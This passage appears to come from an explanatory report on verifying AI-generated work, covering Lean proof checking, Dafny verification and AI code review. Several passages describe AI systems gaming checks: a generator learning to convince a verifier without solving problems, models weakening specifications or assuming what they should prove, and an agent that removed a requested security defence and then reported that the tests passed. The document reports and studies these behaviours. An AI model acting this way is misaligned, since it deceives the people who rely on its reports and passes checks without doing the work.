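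Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on problems it solved less than 20 per cent of the time. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round but accuracy soon stopped improving, so the generator was getting better at convincing the verifier but not at solving problems. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped a little. With the new method, accuracy on the hard mathematics problems reached 27.4 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for a model four times as large without a verifier. On science questions the generator had never solved in earlier trials, accuracy rose from 1.5 to 21.0 per cent.

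They then used the trained verifier to improve a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary training with verifiable rewards. They continued the generator's training, now giving it the verifier's feedback after each attempt. The reward still depended only on whether the last answer matched the answer key, so bad feedback could mislead the generator but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

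Wu and Raghunathan had expected the generator to get better at using feedback, but its first attempts, made before any feedback, also improved. On the hard mathematics problems, the accuracy of these attempts rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent. More of the ordinary training brought no improvement.

A further test suggests that about four fifths of the gain in first-attempt accuracy came from practising with feedback at all, rather than from training the verifier. Across both sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier, and to 29.8 per cent when the generator gave itself feedback without special training. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of correction, when accuracy was 43.3 per cent with it and 39.4 per cent without. Both versions needed an answer key to provide the reward, and Wu and Raghunathan have not yet tested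 the method on code or open-ended work.

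## Why does the design work so well in theorem proving, and does it carry over to software?

In theorem proving, the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, so a generator has very little to exploit. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has exactly one meaning. Mathematicians most often use Lean, introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to choose Lean is its library, Mathlib, a large body of verified mathematics that new proofs can build on.

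### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean. If a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n.

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement, which introduces four natural numbers and two assumptions, ha and hb, and then gives the conclusion. The last line is the proof. The command rw, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then uses a library theorem to expand 2(m + n) into 2m + 2n. Both sides are now the same, so the proof is finished. If the conclusion had 3 * (m + n) instead, the two sides would still differ and Lean would report an error.

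The command rw is itself a program and may contain bugs, so Lean checks its output. rw produces a fully explicit proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A faulty or malicious proof-writing program can waste computing time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other people can also export the proof and check it with a different program.

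Long proofs need this reliability because a single false step can ruin everything after it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each accepted theorem had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, about 30 would be false on average, and the chance that all of them were sound would be less than one in a trillion.

The kernel can still have faults, and one came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction,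 from which anything follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote in a different language. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, by contrast, points out that it took two unrelated bugs for both programs to accept the disproof, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so the current version would probably have rejected the disproof. As with Weaver's reward models, an extra checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

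Lean now comes with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so anyone who doubts a result there can repeat the check.

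### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is a generator that learns from such a checker (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Nature, 2025). Its developers first needed far more formal problems than people had written, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem.

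AlphaProof then searches for both a proof and a disproof of each statement. A neural network suggests a command such as rw, and Lean runs it and returns whatever remains to be proved. The search builds a tree of partial proofs and spends more time on the promising branches. If a command splits the goal into several parts, the system has to prove them all. Once Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it. The improved network then solves some problems that were previously too hard, and trains on those solutions too.

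Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the network can still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated problem. AlphaProof can also train on statements that nobody has proved, and it is rewarded only if the whole proof is valid. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, could train only on problems with known answers, and it was rewarded for a right answer even if the reasoning was faulty.

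For hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for some problems, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation here would have meant solving the wrong problem.

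Companies now use a similar division of labour for research. The start-up Axiom's system translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that mathematicians then write an explanation for human readers.

### Verifiers that read ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and a language model can judge those directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier to score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and list its flaws. A verifier rewarded only for the right score could invent flaws in a bad proof, so another model checked whether the flaws were real. This check raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the checking model itself.

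The trained verifier then supplied the reward for a generator. On hard problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times, and used the criticism to write better ones. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

The system stopped early only when a proof had passed all 64 judgements. If each judgement independently missed a particular error 90 per cent of the time, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But the judgements all come from the same model, and if it can't identify why a step is wrong, repeating the check may not help.

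Research problems are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which ones have a manageable solution. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia has one part that writes a solution in ordinary language, another that looks for errors and a third that makes corrections. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People graded 200 of the solutions that had passed Aletheia's own verifier and found that 137, or 68.5 per cent, were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Several of those 13 were already in the literature.

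People therefore had to grade about 15 solutions to find each useful one. A formal check would have greatly reduced this work, because the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs before anyone read them. But it would not have caught the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question if their Lean statements contained the same misreading, so about four in five of the 63 remaining proofs would still have been useless.

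### The formal proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of copies of Claude had written it in 11 days under one researcher's direction. The theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

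The proof has 13 million lines, and writing it took about 6 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000. In early attempts, the agents failed because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded once they used a platform that stored every statement and its proof in a separate file, which Lean could check independently. An agent could then rely on another agent's theorem without reading its proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt in November, in which 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens. They had some help, including 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the September project had already proved.

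The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), which preserves discussions among Lean users, called it hopeless for people to formalise because of its length, but thought AI might soon manage it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents formalised the proof in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines.

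Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that formalizing the proof exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more notable problems. For the most serious, the team found a different route to the same result. Human checkers had missed real gaps for decades, although the theorem itself held. A person reading the Lean version at 500 lines an hour would need about 43 working years, but nobody has to because Lean's kernel has checked every line.

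On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. Only some of the proofs had been formally checked. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. If they had been fully formalised, the proof with the wrong sign would not have compiled, and the two dependent papers could not have imported its result.

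Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, although it also gives a count of 290, which would be 40 per cent. Roughly 400 papers therefore need ordinary review. At 12 hours of reviewers' time each, as in the earlier example of journal submissions, that would be 4,800 hours, or more than two working years. For a paper with a complete formal proof, a Lean expert can often compare the formal statement with the written theorem fairly easily. At an assumed ten minutes each, 250 such papers would take about 42 hours.

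The ten-minute check establishes only that the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to know why it is true, or to use the idea elsewhere, still has to read the argument. Running the check can also take some effort. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the Fermat proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

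Formalising a paper used to take so much work that few authors would have considered it. Taylor now provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. If journals asked for a Lean proof with each submission, authors would do most of the work of checking, and reviewers could spend their time judging whether the result is interesting.

### What the kernel leaves for people to check

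The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal statement may differ from what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because someone can then prove the wrong statement and the kernel will accept the proof.

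Something like this happened with problem 124 in the Erdős database. It asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version that counted 1 as a power of every base (for example, 3⁰ = 1). An earlier paper by Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version without the low powers, and that version was still open. Erdős's later wording was ambiguous, and the Lean statement followed the easier reading. The proof was valid, but early reports that AI had solved the problem had to be corrected.

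For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code states a different theorem from the paper's main one. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who takes "with Lean code" to mean that a computer has checked the main result would be wrong in about one case in eight.

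Even a short statement can depend on many definitions. Axiom's formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of them, because Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. AI wrote these definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so no proof could exist. But this reasoning applies only to mistakes that make the list too short. If the definition of one of the infinite families included groups it shouldn't, the theorem would become easier to prove.

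A proof can also rest on assumptions that its author has added. Lean lets authors declare new axioms or leave a gap with the word "sorry", and an author who assumes the conclusion can prove anything. These additions are easy to find because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Anthropic reports that Buzzard confirmed the Fermat proof uses "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

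A formal proof may also fail to verify the written proof that accompanies it. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the accompanying Lean proof follows a different argument from the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds. But if they are right about the mismatch, the written argument, which other mathematicians will learn from and reuse, has not been formally checked and could contain an error.

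Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is a worst-case result, like those in the dispute over Wentworth's post, and most authors can explain what they meant.

The kernel also can't judge whether a result is worth having. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. The code is also of limited use to people who want to build on it, because it isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do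 lasting damage. For example, thousands of later proofs could come to depend on a poor definition, which would then be very hard to replace.

### From theorems to programs

Program verifiers apply the same method to software. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, whereas a test suite can try only some inputs. Dafny relies on an automatic logic solver much larger than Lean's kernel, so there is more software to trust, but such solvers are still far more reliable than a language model's assessment.

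Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for a number x in a list and returns a position i. Positions start at 0. The specification has three conditions:

- i is at least 0 and at most the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the entry at position i is x.
- No entry before position i is x.

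Together, these allow only one answer for any list: the first position where x occurs, or the length of the list if x doesn't occur. The code goes through the list from the start and stops when it finds x. The verifier also needs a hint, called a loop invariant, which here is that none of the entries passed so far is x. This is true at the start and stays true after each step, so it is true when the program stops.

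Removing one condition can make the specification almost worthless. A program that always returns 0 passes without the second condition, and one that always returns the length of the list passes without the third, although it never finds anything. The verifier is correct in both cases, because each program meets the weakened specification.

A model in training could discover this trick, so Ma and colleagues compare the specification in each submitted program with the original. They also look for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. A program gets up to 1 point for the share of the required facts it proves, and 2 more if the whole proof succeeds without cheating. A program that changes the specification loses 1 point and cannot earn the bonus, and one that assumes what it should prove loses 3. A program that proves 80 per cent of the facts without cheating therefore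 scores 0.8, while one that passes by weakening the specification scores at most 0.

The partial credit also lets the model learn when no attempt succeeds completely, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do. On new programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, training with partial credit raised the model's rate of writing both working code and a complete proof from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised it only to 71.0 per cent, and training the model to imitate existing proofs lowered it to 53.2 per cent.

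The team also used SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real Python projects, and the success rate there rose from 56.3 to 100 per cent. But these proofs are about a simplified model of the behaviour each project needs. When the agent also had to repair the project's real code, its repairs passed the project's own tests in 72.5 per cent of cases, up from 59.6 per cent, so proving the model correct evidently doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

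### The cost of verified software before AI

Before AI could write proofs, only a few critical programs were worth the effort of proving correct. The best-known is seL4, an operating system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its C code does what the specification requires. Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including work on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. For 8,700 lines of C, that is more than four and a half hours of proof work per line.

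According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, proof assistants have helped people verify compilers and cryptographic software, but even experts find the work slow and error-prone. The essay reports that Claude Code could do many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person to manage the project. Claude also needed heavy supervision to produce a verified kernel for Lean. Both cases suggest that the effort needed to write proofs has fallen much faster than the effort needed to direct the work.

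It is hard to say by how much. The seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines, and Claude's first Fermat proof, written in 11 days, has 65 times as many. But the November version showed that Claude's first proof was far longer than necessary, and proving a mathematical theorem is different from verifying an operating system. Wiles and others had also already worked out the argument for Fermat, whereas a new program comes without a written proof.

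### Reading the specification

As proofs take less effort to produce, the specification becomes the main thing people have to check. The table compares its length with the amount of material a computer can check against it.

| Work | What the computer checks | What people still have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of proof | A few lines, using Mathlib's definitions |
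| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines of proof | The statement and about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| A typical DafnyBench program | The code and its proof | 16 lines of specification |
| A typical SWE-Proof task | The code and its proof | 117 lines of specification |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 of proof | About 4,900 lines of specification |

A software specification is much harder to check than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its code, and it is written in a language that most programmers can't read. Mathematicians also share definitions. Thousands of people use Mathlib's definition of a prime number, so someone would soon run into a mistake in it. A company's specification for its billing system may have only two or three readers, who will have to change it whenever prices or tax rules change.

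A language model can also translate the requirements into a specification, but then someone has to check the translation. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. The system looks for programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description, because an agent can pass those tests only by disregarding its instructions. In one example, an agent removed a security defence that the task had explicitly asked it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

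In SpecGuard, one agent reads the task description, without seeing the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another agent, running on the same model, translates the tests into Lean. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both, and if none can, the result is a formal proof of the conflict. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the best model detected 72.8 per cent of the conflicts, and another model proved 51.1 per cent of them. With that second model, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1 per cent of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent when the same model judged the tasks without a formal check.

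Biyani and Dvijotham then examined 60 of the proofs by hand, all of which the kernel had accepted, and judged 52 to be faithful to the original task. The other eight, about 13 per cent, were logically sound but mistranslated the task. This is a small sample from one kind of task, but it suggests that a formal proof is much less reliable evidence about a program when nobody has read the specification.

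Besides reading a specification, people can check it by trying it on deliberately bad programs, such as the search program that always returns the length of the list. If the verifier accepts one, the specification is missing a condition. People can also work through a few examples by hand to see whether the specification allows the right answers. Like tests, these methods can expose mistakes but can't show that none are left.

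Some properties are hard to specify. SpecGuard covers only tasks where the result depends on the input, and leaves out programs that run several processes at once or that matter for their effects on other systems. People can specify these programs, but they have to describe every possible order of events, or how the other system will respond. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor works as documented. In 2018, researchers showed that many processors leak secrets through small differences in how long operations take. A program can meet a specification of its results and still leak a password this way, because the specification doesn't cover timing.

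The hardest properties to check are those that people have no exact definition for. A company may want an error message that customers understand, or a web page that is pleasant to use. It can specify that the message has fewer than 20 words and that the page loads within a second, and a verifier can prove both. The message may still make no sense to customers, and the company can only find out by showing it to some of them.

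## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

Most software has no formal specification, so someone has to read the code and judge whether it does what its author meant. Many companies now let a language model read it first. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its coding agent Codex to review pull requests. By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk of the same title that it also reviews every pull request in OpenAI's internal projects.

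### Reading the change or the whole project

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but a change can look correct and still break something elsewhere. Suppose a developer edits a function so that it returns prices in cents instead of dollars. The function may be correct, but if a billing page in another file still expects dollars, it will charge customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer can discover this only by looking up where the rest of the project uses the function. If the reviewer can also run the code, it can place a test order for $5 and check whether the bill comes to $500. If the bill is right, the reviewer can avoid reporting a false alarm.

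OpenAI's evaluation supports this reasoning. GPT-5 found many important problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects when given only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. It caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole project and run code, and training for code review improved its performance further. These results are less reliable than they look because the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the comments found it hard to tell whether a comment was right about code they didn't maintain.

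CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from June 2024 that wrote critiques of code, influenced the design. Trębacz and colleagues say it was meant for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

### When is a comment worth reading?

An AI reviewer can report every possible problem or only the ones it is most sure of. Reporting more raises its recall, the share of real bugs it finds, but usually lowers its precision, the share of its comments that are correct. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that score highly on

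P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an AI reviewer comments on a possible bug that would waste 60 minutes if nobody caught it now. A developer needs 10 minutes to check the comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the comment has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, posting it saves 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 37 minutes, on average. If the chance is 15 per cent, posting it loses 5.25 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not post it. The break-even point is about 23 per cent. For a bug that would waste ten hours, it falls to about 2.5 per cent, so a reviewer should report even an unlikely bug if it would do enough damage.

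Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. Trębacz described comments that looked wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right. At 60 minutes, the comment with an 80 per cent chance of being correct would be worth −13 minutes. A reviewer that can run code could shorten the check by supplying an input that makes the program fail, which the developer can try immediately.

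The formula omits bugs that the reviewer never mentions. A reviewer can therefore make excellent comments and still miss most of the bugs, so its recall needs a separate test.

### A judge for training and a reviewer for people

The best balance between false alarms and missed errors is different when an AI reviewer provides the reward in training. Nobody reads its comments, so false alarms don't take up developers' time, but the generator learns to repeat errors the reviewer misses. OpenAI therefore accepts an oversensitive reviewer in training. That reviewer can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

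Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier both to train code generators and to review code for people could make it fail at both. A generator trained to satisfy an oversensitive verifier may write overcautious or oddly styled code, which frustrates users and is harder to review. This is a form of reward hacking, and it is one reason OpenAI trains the reviewer for people separately.

Researchers have also trained verifiers to judge programs without running them, which avoids the need to set up a working environment for each one. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026; unrelated to Google DeepMind's mathematics agent) gave models two to five programs for a competition problem, exactly one of which passed all the tests. A model earned a reward of 1 for picking that program and 0 otherwise.

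After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, picked the right program 88 per cent of the time on new problems, compared with about 32 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when stronger models had written the programs, but to 67 per cent when the wrong programs passed 70 to 90 per cent of the tests. A good generator's mistakes are likely to be programs that nearly work, so the 67 per cent figure is more relevant to training such a generator. The task is also easier than real review in one respect, because one of the programs is always right.

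Allowing longer reasoning made a large difference. The same model reached only 73 per cent when its output was limited to about 4,000 tokens during training. Giving a less trained verifier more attempts at each judgement didn't make up for the missing training.

### What OpenAI's own figures show

Codex's reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46 per cent of these comments, compared with 53 per cent of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about as well on AI-written code as on human-written code.

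The two percentages are weak evidence for this. Authors may ignore a correct comment, and they may care less about code they didn't write. More importantly, the percentages cover only problems that the reviewer mentioned. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same bug, and a bug that gets no comment doesn't change either percentage.

OpenAI also tested how much computation a review needs. The researchers collected real problems that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, then counted how many a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with different token budgets. It caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, and a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. This fits the idea that a reviewer needs only one good objection to reject a change, while writing a correct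 change may take a long search. But as the budget shrank, the share of problems found fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The test includes only problems that people had already confirmed. If the newer reviewer finds something else, the test can't show whether that finding is right, and the reviewer isn't penalized for missing problems that everyone else missed too. Since the confirmed problems came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer, they are likely to be the kind that such reviewers find easily. The experiment shows that some checking takes little computation, but it doesn't show what share of all serious bugs a reviewer would catch with so little.

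### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Tests from 2026 disagree widely. In March, *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reported that none of eight models found more than 31 per cent of the problems that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Nutanix, a cloud software company, tested nine systems on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1 per cent, although AI judges rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful. A team that judged it only by the quality of its comments would have greatly overrated it.

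*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest result. The study tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people had found the rest later. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its five most important comments. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. A model from five months earlier found 47.7 per cent. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells an AI reviewer, so they are less independent than Nutanix's team.

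Much of the difference is probably due to the models, since the best systems in Nutanix's test used older ones, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Yang and colleagues' agents could also explore the whole project, while the simpler of Nutanix's two set-ups showed the model only the changes. The bugs also came from different projects, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

On two large private codebases at one company, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 per cent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project or testing the running program. Running code made up only about 8 per cent of the agents' actions.

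Most failures were errors of judgement. Across the models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 per cent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. In one case, every model approved a condition that did not work as intended, even though a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, which can vary even more. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), another study gave twelve current models matching correct and faulty computer hardware designs. Eleven missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. If 5 per cent of designs were faulty and a model missed 3.5 per cent of those, about 72 per cent of its rejections would be justified at the lowest false-alarm rate, but only 8 per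 cent at the highest. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can also make models find fault with correct code.

Whether a person still needs to read a change that an AI reviewer has passed depends on how common bugs were before the review. If 200 of 1,000 changes have serious bugs, a reviewer that catches 72 per cent of them and raises no false alarms leaves a bug in 6.5 per cent of the changes it passes. If only 50 have one, the share is 1.5 per cent. In the earlier example of AI-drafted reports, a human check was worthwhile above 3.5 per cent. With the same costs, people should still read the passed changes in the first case but could skip them in the second. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that AI review can replace human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

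### When writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

Multiplying error rates underestimates how many errors survive a review if the writer and the reviewer share blind spots. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 programs wrong, and a reviewer normally misses 10 per cent of wrong programs. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of two wrong programs getting through. But suppose 12 of the 20 are wrong because the model misunderstood the task, and the reviewer misunderstands it in the same way. The reviewer then misses all 12 and, on average, 0.8 of the other eight, so 12.8 get through. A second review of the same kind would catch only about 0.7 more.

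Different models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they made the same mistake, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

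*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to code review, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the material, found 37.3 per cent of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 42.7 per cent. Together the two reviews found 56.7 per cent, less than the 64 per cent or so expected if their misses had been independent. Two reviews by Claude found only 42.7 per cent, so using a different model helped.

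The gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the experiment was too small to tell them apart. Song also could not check all of Claude's results against the original output. Planted errors are an imperfect test of shared blind spots because they don't come from the writer's own misunderstanding.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used programs written by models, with whatever mistakes the models had made. The reviewer read a solution to one of 116 competition problems and returned a final version, but could not run the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

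| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so it could recognise many of its mistakes on a second look. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. A reviewer from another company can therefore do harm if it is weaker than the writer. Claude's reviews of Codex's programs brought the largest improvement, but Claude did slightly better by writing the programs itself, at about half the cost.

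### Do models go easy on their own code?

A model can also overrate a program because it wrote it, even when it can see that the program has a fault. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for real software and rate whether they were correct. When models rated the repairs in a new conversation, they scored the working repair above the faulty one in 99 per cent of pairs. When they rated each repair in the same reply that contained it, this fell to 89 per cent, mainly because they overrated the faulty ones. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code if they had just written the patch.

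Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the layout of the conversation matters more than the label. Developers can avoid most of this problem by starting a new conversation for the review. In Song's experiment, a new conversation raised the overall score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. This small gain is compatible with the larger effect because Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, and Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias for work the model hadn't just produced.

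Models hardly recognise their own code in a new conversation. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models one program at a time and asked whether they had written it. Their accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent after correcting for how readily each model said yes, and guessing would give 50. When the models had to pick their own program from two, they mostly picked the longer one. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, clearly preferred its own programs when it judged quality without being told who wrote them. This preference disappeared after Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type labels and replaced the variable names.

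Removing a program's style and reviewing it in a new conversation can make the judgement fairer. Neither helps if the reviewer misunderstands the task the same way the writer did.

### Do people check less after a machine has checked?

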